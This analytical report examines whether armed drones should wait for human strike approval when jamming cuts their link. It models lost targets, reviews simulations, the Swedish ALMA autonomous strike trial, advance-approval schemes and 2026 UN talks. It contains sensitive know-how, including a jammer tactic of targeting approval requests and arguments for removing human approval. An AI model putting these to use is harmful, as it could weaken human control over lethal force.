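If jamming blocks the link 70 percent of the time, in outages that average five minutes, waiting for approval means losing at least 3 percent of the targets that stay exposed for two hours, 27 percent of those exposed for ten minutes, and 75 percent of those exposed for one minute. These figures come from a simple model made for this reference as an illustration, and its inputs are invented. The published evidence on how long targets stay exposed is limited and mostly old.

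### A model of the wait

The model uses four quantities. The link works for a fraction *u* of the time, and its outages last *D* on average. Once a drone has found a target, the target stays exposed, meaning findable and attackable, for *T* on average. One exchange takes *s*, which covers sending the picture, deciding and sending the reply. The drone asks at once if the link works, and otherwise as soon as it returns. The chance that approval arrives in time is then at most

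exp(−*s*/*T*) × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × *T*/(*T* + *D*)]

The bracketed term is the chance that the drone can request approval while the target is still there. With probability *u*, the link is working when the drone finds the target. Otherwise, the link must return before the target leaves, which happens with probability *T*/(*T* + *D*). This probability is one half if outages last as long as exposures on average, and one third if they last twice as long.

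The factor in front, exp(−*s*/*T*), is the chance that the target then stays for the length of the exchange.

Both parts assume that the lengths of outages and exposures are exponentially distributed, so an outage that has lasted ten minutes is as likely to end in the next minute as one that has just begun. The model can therefore leave out how long the link had been down when the drone found the target.

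The true figure is lower because the formula assumes that the link holds until the exchange is complete. With *u* = 0.3 and five-minute outages, the link works for about two minutes at a time, so it drops during roughly one in five half-minute exchanges. The last column of the table shows the result if the drone has to restart the exchange each time.

| Average exposure | Link never fails | Jammed link, at most | Jammed link, broken exchanges start again |
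|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 99.6% | 97% | 96% |
| Ten minutes | 95% | 73% | 67% |
| One minute | 61% | 25% | 21% |

Jamming causes only part of the loss among one-minute targets. Even over a perfect link, two in five leave during the half-minute approval exchange. The model also omits the backlog of requests the supervisor would face after an outage, which would lower the figures for jammed links further.

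Real exposure times don't follow an exponential distribution exactly. If a launcher always stayed for exactly ten minutes after the drone found it, the 73 percent would rise to 90. If its crew always stopped for ten minutes and the drone found it at a random moment during the stop, the figure would drop to 65. The average exposure time alone therefore doesn't give a good estimate.

### What a jammer can gain

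An enemy can block more approvals with the same amount of jamming by grouping it into longer outages. If he still jams 70 percent of the time, but in blocks that average 20 minutes instead of five, the chance of approval for a ten-minute target falls from 73 to 51 percent. With hour-long blocks, it falls to 38 percent. The chance for one-minute targets falls less, from 25 to 19 percent, because they seldom outlast even a short outage.

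Long blocks also leave long gaps in which the supervisor can easily approve strikes. The enemy does better if he jams only when a drone makes a request. Suppose he detects 80 percent of requests and jams each time until the target has gone, so that the drone can no longer wait out the jamming. Only the requests he misses can then be approved, and approval succeeds about 20 percent of the time for two-hour targets, 19 percent for ten-minute ones and 12 percent for one-minute ones.

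If drones find a launcher three times a day and it stays ten minutes each time, this kind of jammer transmits for at most half an hour a day, compared with almost 17 hours for the jammer in the original example. The link would work 98 percent of the time. Putting that average into the formula would suggest that 94 percent of approvals arrive, when the real figure is 19 percent. Records of a link's overall reliability are therefore nearly useless for judging deferral unless they show whether the link worked in the minutes after each request.

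Detecting a weak, spread signal is difficult, so 80 percent may be too generous to the enemy. Drones could also send dummy requests to make the jammer transmit when no real request is pending, though this risks revealing the drones. Against a two-hour target, the jammer has to stay on for hours, which gives a second drone plenty of time to fly the request back.

### How long targets stay exposed

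The best-known exposure times come from the 1991 Gulf War, when American and allied aircraft hunted the trucks from which Iraq launched Scud missiles. According to Time's *Iraq*, American planners believed a crew needed half an hour to pack up and leave after firing, but some crews left in as little as six minutes and hid in places such as caves.

The attackers were much slower. According to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea*, word of a launch typically took at least thirty minutes to pass from a satellite to a command center in Riyadh, then to a command plane and finally to a strike aircraft. Under the model, if crews stayed for six minutes on average, fewer than one launcher in a hundred would still be in place when the message arrived.

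Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports one critic's contested claim that the air raids did not destroy a single mobile launcher. Even if he was right, the Scud hunt provides little evidence about how many targets are lost by waiting for approval, because the delay came from finding the launcher and passing its position along. The magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* likewise explains that locating launchers took longer than the Iraqis needed to fire and drive away.

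A drone already overhead removes most of that delay. With the same jamming, the supervisor has a 63 percent chance of approving a strike in time if the target is exposed for six minutes. The chance is higher if the drone spots the launcher before it fires. According to The National Interest, Iraqi crews had cut their setup time from two hours to half an hour. Adding that half hour to the six minutes after launch gives 36 minutes of exposure and a 90 percent chance of approval in time. But the journalist Rick Atkinson told PBS Frontline, in *Atkinson on the scuds*, that he recalled launchers setting up in minutes, which would bring the chance back down toward 63 percent.

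General John Jumper, as head of Air Combat Command, later challenged the US Air Force to strike faster and destroy emerging targets in "single-digit minutes," according to *Compressing the Kill Chain*. A half-minute approval fits easily within nine minutes, but one average outage in the model takes up more than half that time.

How long a target stays exposed also depends on whether the drone keeps watching it. A launcher that drives away while a drone follows it stays exposed until it reaches a cave or the drone loses track of it. If the drone looks away, finding the launcher again is much harder. Marzolf, in *Time-Critical Targeting*, a study of why the Air Force kept losing such targets, considers the area a search munition would have to cover to find a fleeing vehicle again. After five minutes at 10 meters per second, a vehicle can be anywhere within 3 kilometers of where it was last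 seen, a circle of 28 square kilometers. Under deferral, a drone that keeps watching through an outage should therefore lose far fewer targets than one that flies home or climbs out of view to look for a signal.

The 1991 figures are also for large, unwieldy missiles. Modern self-propelled guns can fire and drive off within minutes, and a pickup truck with a mortar can leave sooner. Ukraine's published mission counts don't show how long targets were exposed.

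### What simulations have found

The closest experiment on delayed approval is in Southern's (2010) MIT master's thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*. Southern ran 3,780 simulated missions in which four vehicles had ten minutes to search for ten moving targets. Software simulated the human operator, who had to identify each target and later approve the weapon launch. The software's response times were based on an earlier experiment with 30 people.

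Delaying each message by four seconds reduced the share of hostile targets destroyed by almost 10 percentage points, and a ten-second delay reduced it by about 17. Those are heavy losses, since the average over all the missions was only 25 percent. Delays barely affected the search; the area covered and the number of targets found each fell by 2 to 4 points with a short delay and then leveled off.

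Approving the launch was only one source of the loss. Before the armed drone could attack, the operator had to confirm that the target was hostile and approve a task list that included the attack, and the vehicles had to agree which of them would carry it out. Every step needed messages, and in the most sparsely connected network, where messages passed from vehicle to vehicle, a ten-second delay could grow to 40 seconds before news of a target reached the control station.

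While the armed drone waited for the operator to answer its final request, for approval to launch, it was watching the target and could not lose it. The wait used up mission time, but the target could escape only during the earlier steps. Designers who want to keep human approval should therefore look for other exchanges to remove. In the waiting model, a strike that needs four half-minute exchanges has at most a 63 percent chance of success against a ten-minute target, compared with 73 percent for a strike that needs only one. Against a one-minute target, the figures are 6 percent and 25 percent.

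Southern also tested whether prompting the operator to review the plan more or less often could make up for poor communications, and found no evidence that it did. The simulated operator's behavior under delay is a guess, because it was modeled on participants who worked without the added delays.

The simulation could not show any benefit from human judgment because every image was unambiguous and its rules prevented the operator from misidentifying a target. Southern also did not run the same missions without the approval steps. The results therefore measure how delay harms a system that requires approval, but not how many more targets the system would have destroyed, or how many mistakes it would have made, without approval.

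*Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006) gives mistakes a larger role in its mathematical model of an armed drone with a human operator. The operator has a limited time to classify each target as valuable or worthless, then decides whether to fire. The chance of a correct classification rises with time toward a limit. Berman applies the model to a rocket launcher that fires and hides, and to air defense batteries. The baseline time for classification is one minute for the launcher and two minutes for the batteries.

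The shortest exchange time *s* is not always best, because a supervisor who takes 30 seconds to decide instead of 15 will probably make fewer mistakes. Over a perfect link, the extra 15 seconds make her miss 22 percent of the one-minute targets she would otherwise have caught, but only about 0.2 percent of the two-hour ones. She should therefore take longer over a parked battery than over a launcher that is about to leave, which requires an estimate of how long each target will stay.

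### Lost targets against wrong attacks

A force that drops the approval rule no longer loses targets by waiting, but its drones also attack every object their software mistakes for a target. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are launchers and ten are logging trucks. Of the requests that reach the supervisor in time, she approves 95 percent of those for launchers and, by mistake, 20 percent of those for trucks. Without her, the drones would attack all 100. The table uses the model's jammed link and assumes that trucks stay exposed for as long as launchers.

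| Average exposure | Launchers lost | Wrong attacks avoided | Of these, refused by the supervisor | Launchers lost per wrong attack avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 7 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Ten minutes | 28 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| One minute | 69 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 |

For two-hour targets, the approval rule prevents more than one wrong attack for each launcher it loses, but for one-minute targets it loses about seven launchers for each wrong attack it prevents. In the one-minute case, most of the trucks, like most of the launchers, escape because nobody answered in time rather than through the supervisor's judgment.

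The last column depends even more on how often the software is right, so its error rate is the most important number in any argument for or against waiting. If half of its proposals were trucks, the rule would lose only 0.8 launchers for each wrong attack avoided, even for one-minute targets. If 99 in 100 were launchers, it would lose 79.

That error rate depends on how many harmless objects in the area look like launchers. Software that performed well in an empty desert could be wrong most of the time beside a truck depot, and the enemy can raise the error rate by putting out decoys. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, studies an autonomous munition that searches for one target among randomly scattered false ones, and assumes that planners can estimate the density of false targets from intelligence.

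The counts also treat every lost target as lost for good. A supply truck that drives away today may be just as easy to find tomorrow. If the drones find a launcher on five separate occasions, and the supervisor has an independent 25 percent chance of approving in time on each, she has a 76 percent chance of doing so at least once. But a later approval would come too late if the launcher was about to fire at a city when the drones first found it.

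A commander also cannot settle the matter by deciding how many launchers would justify one wrong attack, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies even when waiting means losing targets.

Forces that can't catch their targets in time may start attacking places where a target might be. The National Interest estimates that about half of the air-dropped weapons used in the Scud hunt went to possible hiding places, including highway overpasses and nearby buildings. A drone that watches a real launcher while waiting for approval is better than that, even if it often loses the launcher.

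Research on search munitions hasn't supplied the numbers needed to compare attacks with and without human approval. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) reported that analysts lacked adequate tools for judging such weapons. *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) compared unaided operators with automation in acquiring targets. To measure how many targets are lost by waiting for approval, an exercise would have to keep the drones and their software the same and change only whether they need permission to attack.

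The testers would need to know what every proposed target really was, including those nobody attacked. They would record when each request went out, whether the link worked during the following minutes, what the supervisor answered, and when the drone finally lost the target. They would also follow the lost targets to see whether the drones found them again and what damage those targets did in the meantime. With simulated weapons, they could have the software mark each attack it would have made without permission, and so get results with and without approval from a single flight.

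### Fixed, mobile and incoming targets

Military planners sort targets partly by how long they stay in one place. The National Academies' *2002 Assessment of the Office of Naval Research's Air and Surface Weapons* describes a Navy research program that had separate categories for relocatable targets, mobile targets that stop only briefly, targets on the move, and hard or deeply buried targets.

Waiting for approval loses almost no fixed targets, such as bunkers and bridges. A person can usually approve them before takeoff, and even if a drone discovers a bunker in flight, an outage of several hours makes little difference. But an enemy who expects air attacks keeps valuable things away from fixed sites. Atkinson says that Iraq had prepared some 30 fixed sites for launching Scuds and never used any.

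Relocatable targets, such as a headquarters in tents or an air defense battery that moves once a day, resemble the two-hour case. Waiting is reasonable as long as the drone can survive nearby. An active battery may shoot the drone down before the reply arrives, so how long the drone survives can matter more than how long the battery stays exposed.

Mobile launchers fall anywhere between the ten-minute and one-minute cases, and the approval rule causes the greatest losses among them. A force can reduce these losses by following the launchers longer or by making the approval exchange quicker. If it can do neither and the launchers are about to fire, the supervisor has to accept losing most of them.

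Defense against incoming weapons is different because the attacker sets the time limit and every missed weapon can harm the defender. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without human approval for each intercept. The publication also argues that requiring approval each time in a mass attack could cause more deaths than letting a supervised system fire by itself. US Directive 3000.09 already allows on-the-loop weapons for urgent defense of installations and vehicles against mass attacks.

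The argument that waiting for approval loses targets is hard to answer for fast missiles, because a half-minute exchange may take longer than the missile's remaining flight, but it is weaker for slow drones. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 meters per second takes ten minutes to cross 30 kilometers, so an operator could approve intercepting one drone or several. Approving the interception of 100 drones, at 15 seconds each, would take her 25 minutes.

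A wrong decision also usually does less harm in air defense, because an incoming drone or missile has nobody aboard. But in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, and killed three airmen. An operator guarding a base often sits close enough to the launcher to control it by cable, so she can at least stop the system while it is firing. The supervisor of a strike drone eighty kilometers away may be unable to stop an attack once it has begun.

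## Will armed forces keep the approval rule when the link fails?

Armed forces will probably keep the approval rule where waiting does them little harm and relax it where jamming makes them lose targets they badly want. A drone that waits for approval can already do everything else an attack requires, so its owner can remove the wait by changing a setting. The published cases include no force that did this because it was losing targets to jamming, though Russia, Ukraine and a Swedish company have all flown drones that attacked without human approval. A force that wants to keep some human judgment can accept losing some targets, or it can have a person decide before takeoff, when jamming can't interfere.

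### The changed setting

Under deferral, the supervisor only decides whether to strike, and the drone does everything else. Deferral therefore seems unstable, because a commander who keeps missing chances to hit launchers has a strong reason to change the drones' instructions and can do so without new aircraft. In the waiting model, jamming and delay together make him miss at least 27 percent of the targets that stay exposed for ten minutes.

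CODE worked this way, and Tousley expected the rules of engagement to decide whether its drones requested approval. Newer software makes the change just as easy. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a technical post by a Swedish software company, describes a drone with separate modules for searching, locating targets, ranking them, flying to a target's last known position and closing in. The search module can run without starting an attack. Scaleout writes that customers can therefore use the system at "different levels of autonomy" to suit the mission, the aircraft and the rules of engagement.

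The same design would also make it easy to add an approval step. Scaleout's drone stores what it detects and sends the record to a ground station whenever it has a link, which is most of what a request for approval involves. The customer would then decide whether the drone must request approval, and the design suits both options equally.

Commanders have other reasons to want the change. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Fedorov, as defense minister, said that the country had to get operators off the battlefield, first by letting them control drones from anywhere in Ukraine and eventually through full autonomy. Operators far from the front are safer, but they depend on longer links, which give the enemy more to attack, so moving them could add to the pressure for full autonomy.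 The article also warns that approval can become a formality once there are more targets than people can review, in which case nobody needs to change the setting.

Armed forces might still keep the approval rule, even though drones can easily be changed to strike without it. Rules can hold when nothing physical stops people from breaking them. Armies, for example, rely on orders, training and courts to keep soldiers from shooting prisoners, since nothing in a rifle prevents it. The comparison has limits, because a new setting can apply to every drone at once, and a drone can't refuse an unlawful order or report it.

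Designers could make the approval rule harder to drop. American nuclear weapons carry locks, called permissive action links, that prevent arming until someone enters a code. A drone's warhead could likewise require a new code for each target, produced only by the supervisor's equipment. A commander could still load codes before takeoff, but someone would have to issue them, which would leave a record that investigators could find. The lock would be better at stopping a unit from changing the rule on its own than at stopping an army that had decided to change it.

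When jamming defeated large numbers of piloted drones in Ukraine, both armies turned to fiber-optic cable and terminal guidance, which leave the choice of target to a person. Confirmed cases of full autonomy are few by comparison. But those remedies suit short flights with a pilot watching video. A drone hunting launchers 80 kilometers from its supervisor can't trail a cable that long, and the supervisor can't mark a target on live video over a low-bandwidth link. The commander would have fewer ways to recover the strikes lost to a failed link without dropping the approval rule.

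### The ALMA trial

In January 2026, a drone in Sweden chose and attacked a target while a pilot who could have intervened stood by. The trial was part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) program, in which the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors is developing a cheap drone that searches an area until it finds something to attack. Scaleout supplied the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the mission needed no manual input after someone pressed a button to start it. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armored engineering vehicle above the other targets it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in less than 320 seconds.

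TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* confirms that the human operator could have stepped in, so he presumably had a working link. A half-minute request for approval would have lengthened the mission by about a tenth. Neither jamming nor urgency explains why the drone didn't request approval. More likely, the companies wanted to show a drone that jamming couldn't stop, and pausing for the operator's approval would have weakened the demonstration.

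People had made some of the decisions in advance. The engineering vehicle was the most valuable type on the mission's list, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) notes that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* likewise describes onboard software that selects targets according to the mission's requirements. This resembles approving a class of targets in advance, in a test where a mistake would have hurt nobody.

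The trial is good evidence that a small drone can carry out the whole attack. Similar software ran on a board that hobbyists can buy, in what Tom's Hardware describes as a separate Swedish demonstration. But the trial is weak evidence of what commanders will do, because no army was losing targets or had to choose whether to keep the approval rule. The label "NATO drone" overstates NATO's role. NATO's accelerator for new defense technology gave Scaleout 100,000 euros in development funding, and Tom's Hardware notes that no NATO order or combat use has followed.

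In the same month, the drone software company Auterion kept human authorization in a live-fire test in Florida. According to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorized their strikes, and the drones hit three targets at the same time. Companies can evidently sell drone teams that keep human authorization.

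### Replacing the rule, or living with it

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey calls human approval of every strike "effectively dead." Approval requires a link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention for the decision, and he argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He also thinks the rule does harm where it survives only in name, because when an operator approves the software's targets within seconds, the software's choice is made to look like a human decision.

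As an example of muddled thinking, Carey quotes Britain's armed forces minister, who said that there "must be a human in the loop" but also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required." Carey doesn't give the minister's name or the occasion, so it is unclear what kind of weapon the minister meant. The two remarks are compatible if approval is the normal setting and removing it is an exception, which is roughly how Tousley described CODE. But a commander who is losing launchers to jamming will find it easy to conclude that the exception is "required."

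Carey's claim that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none fits an overloaded operator better than a jammed link. An operator who approves everything lets attacks go ahead without protecting anyone. When jamming blocks an approval, the attack fails, but the people near the target remain as safe from the drone as before. The failed attack gives a commander a reason to want a different rule, but it doesn't support Carey's claim.

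Carey would move the human decision to an earlier point, when a commander chooses which program a system will run. A program sets the kinds of target the system may attack, the rules for attacking them and the degree of autonomy. Each system would carry a certified rating for each program it might run. Commanders already choose among such programs on Aegis warships, where they don't approve every interception. Carey thinks a program alone would not be enough for a drone, because it may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field in one flight.

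Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each and set a limit on the drone's autonomy there for a fixed period. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change its behavior at a boundary or a deadline without receiving a message. Armies already control fire in a similar way, with no-fire areas and "kill boxes" that they open and close at set times.

This plan keeps more of deferral than Carey's verdict on deferral suggests. In a cell that contains a hospital, a drone without a high enough rating would need direct human control. When a cell's period ends, the drone would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new permission. In either case, the drone couldn't attack if jamming had cut the link. Carey's plan would therefore lose targets too, though mostly in places that a commander had judged dangerous for bystanders.

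Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues instead for keeping a human on the loop. He describes this preference as "more than a normative one," which makes it a practical matter as well as a moral one. A link is useful in practice because a supervisor can call off an attack when she learns that friendly troops have moved, or send the drone new software after the enemy changes its camouflage.

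However, Schwencke's on-the-loop tether is looser than deferral, and under jamming it protects nobody unless the drone must stop when it loses contact.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy advocacy group ARI, argues that even with a working link, automation bias, short decision times and the speed of the machines turn on-the-loop supervision into rubber-stamping. This is a good reason not to count on a supervisor to catch each mistaken target. She could still usefully make much simpler decisions, such as recalling the whole group because a ceasefire has begun.

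Others would put human control ahead of the mission. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A force that followed these proposals would have to let some targets go when its link failed.

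The best reason to accept that loss is that nobody can undo an attack on a family, whereas a drone may find a lost launcher again. But if the launcher fires first, the people it hits suffer because the drone held its fire. Human judgment can also choose the wrong people to kill. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment despite the failure named in his title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, and opens with a firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009.

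Supporters of full autonomy in a major war cite the enemy's apparent willingness to use it. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024) argued that better electronic warfare should make the United States reconsider its reluctance to let weapons kill without a human in the loop, since Russia and China appeared to have no such reluctance. Its Russian example was a tank-like robot that might one day operate autonomously, which is weak evidence that Russia is ahead.

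The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the competitive argument more carefully, saying that if one side removes human review, the other side's review becomes both "a safeguard and a structural disadvantage." The article applies this mainly to cyber operations, where it says fewer lives are directly at stake, and concedes that lethal strikes raise harder questions. The speed argument also applies to drones only when targets are exposed very briefly.

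The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, a column for people who buy and fund weapons, suggests that in an intense war between equals a commander might order drones to "Identify and destroy targets" within a defined area. Drones don't tire, and they keep soldiers out of danger. The commander would stay responsible for whatever the drones did. The suggestion applies only where no civilians are present. A battle in open ocean might meet that condition, but the wooded valley would not, because it has a village in it.

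Targeting software is also likely to be least reliable in such a war, because the battlefield would contain new decoys, burned-out vehicles and equipment that neither side had shown in peacetime. ARI warns that software trained in one setting can be confidently wrong in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice.

### Approval before takeoff

Advance approval works despite jamming because it is already stored on the drone. How much human judgment it preserves depends on what the person approves.

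| Approved in advance | What a person still judges | If civilians move in | If navigation drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building at known coordinates | What it is, what stands around it and whether destroying it is worth the expected harm | The drone attacks unless its software notices them | It may hit a neighboring building |
| One vehicle that someone has picked out | The same, as things stood at the time | The same danger, and the vehicle may also drive to them | It may search the wrong place and find a similar vehicle |
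| A class of vehicles in a marked area | Whether such vehicles are worth attacking and whether the area seems empty | Every attack in the area may endanger them | It may attack outside the area |

An expiry time can limit any of these permissions. It restricts how long an old judgment about the target can cause harm, but it doesn't add a new one.

Approval of one vehicle comes closest to deferral, as long as the drone keeps the vehicle in view. If Scaleout's drone loses sight of its target, it can fly to the last known position, keep looking, and resume the attack when it detects the target again with enough confidence. But a detector trained to recognize types of vehicle may tell a launcher from a radar truck but not one launcher from another. If the approved launcher has left and another has parked nearby, the drone could attack a vehicle that nobody approved. A cautious rule would end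 the approval once the drone had lost sight of the vehicle for more than a few seconds.

The commander gives up much more when she approves a class of targets. She can decide that launchers in general are worth attacking, but not whether the long vehicle under the trees is a launcher, whether its crew is trying to surrender, or whether destroying it justifies the risk to the people beside it. She has to judge all of a square cell two kilometers on a side from earlier intelligence. That is nearly 1,000 times as much ground as a picture sharp enough to identify a truck, which covers about 75 by 56 meters.

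That judgment goes out of date. Suppose civilians enter an empty cell at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that someone has entered is 2.5 percent after 15 minutes, 18 percent after two hours and 70 percent after twelve. A short permission is therefore much safer, but it must last long enough for the drone to fly there and search. The average may also be wrong when it matters most, because families leave their homes when fighting starts. If the commander hears that refugees have entered the cell, jamming may prevent her from withdrawing the permission, and the drone could still strike there until the permission expires.

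Navigation drift can carry a permission across a boundary. A drone without satellite positioning can estimate its movement from its own accelerometers, but small errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of

½ × *b* × *t*²

after time *t*. An error of one thousandth of gravity puts the drone off by 18 meters after one minute, 440 meters after five and almost 1.8 kilometers after ten. To be sure of staying inside a cell, the drone may attack only targets that lie farther from the edge than its possible error. In the two-kilometer cell, that leaves 96 percent of the ground after one minute, 31 percent after five and none after about seven and a half.

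Real drones can do better by comparing what their cameras see with stored images of the ground. Scaleout reports that its drone located targets to within one or two meters in the snow. It says the drone flew without "GPS-assisted handholding," but it also lists GPS drift among the sources of error, so the result may not apply when jamming removes satellite positioning. Carey responds that engineers can measure drift, and that nobody should certify a drone for autonomous attacks in a cell where its position is too uncertain. This is sound if the drone also estimates its error in flight and holds fire when the error grows too large. Without that check, a certified drone could attack even when snow or smoke kept its camera from working.

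Frequent software updates pose a more awkward problem for certification. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, told TecnoAndroid that a model trained in the desert won't work well in a city, and that he wants to release several new versions within a single day or operation. Scaleout says its system can send updated models to whole swarms without manual work. These updates would keep the software current as the enemy changes its camouflage, but one version's rating might not apply to the next. Carey admits certification will never be perfect. A force using his scheme would have to retest every update, or let drones with untested updates attack only with a person's approval.

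The map could overload people as well. One side of the kill zone that Carey cites in Ukraine is 25 kilometers deep. Along ten kilometers of front, it covers 250 square kilometers, or 1,000 cells of 500 by 500 meters. An officer who spends 15 seconds on each cell needs more than four hours to renew them all, so she can't keep up if permissions last two hours. With cells of two by two kilometers, she would have nearly two minutes for each, but many cells would contain both a village and a stretch of empty forest. Carey expects AI to draft the maps eventually, with people making the final decision, but a tired officer could approve cells as carelessly as individual targets.

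Advance approval is easiest to defend for a target that a person has picked out, or for a distinctive military vehicle in a small area that someone has watched until shortly before the attack. The drone should return to deferral when the approval period ends, when it can no longer determine its position reliably, or when its software detects anyone who might be a civilian. These limits would let many launchers escape attack. A commander who removed them to hit more launchers would be accepting the risks of full autonomy, even if her orders described the strikes as approved in advance.

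### Geneva in 2026

International talks haven't settled which of these arrangements armed forces may use. In September 2026, the UN's group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but left its legal status open, Anews reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the group concluded that compliance with the laws of war requires human judgment and control. A supervisor who examines a target chip and a commander who marks a cell on a map both exercise judgment, so Carey could accept the principle as easily as someone who wants approval for every strike.

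The definition of an autonomous weapon may have more effect. Under the chair's September reading, any rules that states adopt would cover a drone if a person approved a class of targets in advance, but probably not a drone that attacks only the vehicle a person picked out.

States could read the 2025 draft as either covering or excluding drones that wait for an operator's approval. The draft covers systems that "can" pick and attack a target without an operator, and a drone that waits for approval can do so as soon as someone changes its setting. If states take "can" to mean everything the drone's software allows, the rules would cover many drones that wait for approval. If they consider only the setting in use, an army could move its drones in and out of the rules by changing the setting between missions.

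The review conference of November 16 to 20 gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, so a binding protocol remains possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't given a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee vote the month before.

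Armed forces will therefore probably set their own link-loss rules until at least late 2028, subject to the existing laws of war. The experts could address the central question in one sentence stating whether a weapon that loses contact with its operator may ever attack targets it was not allowed to attack before.
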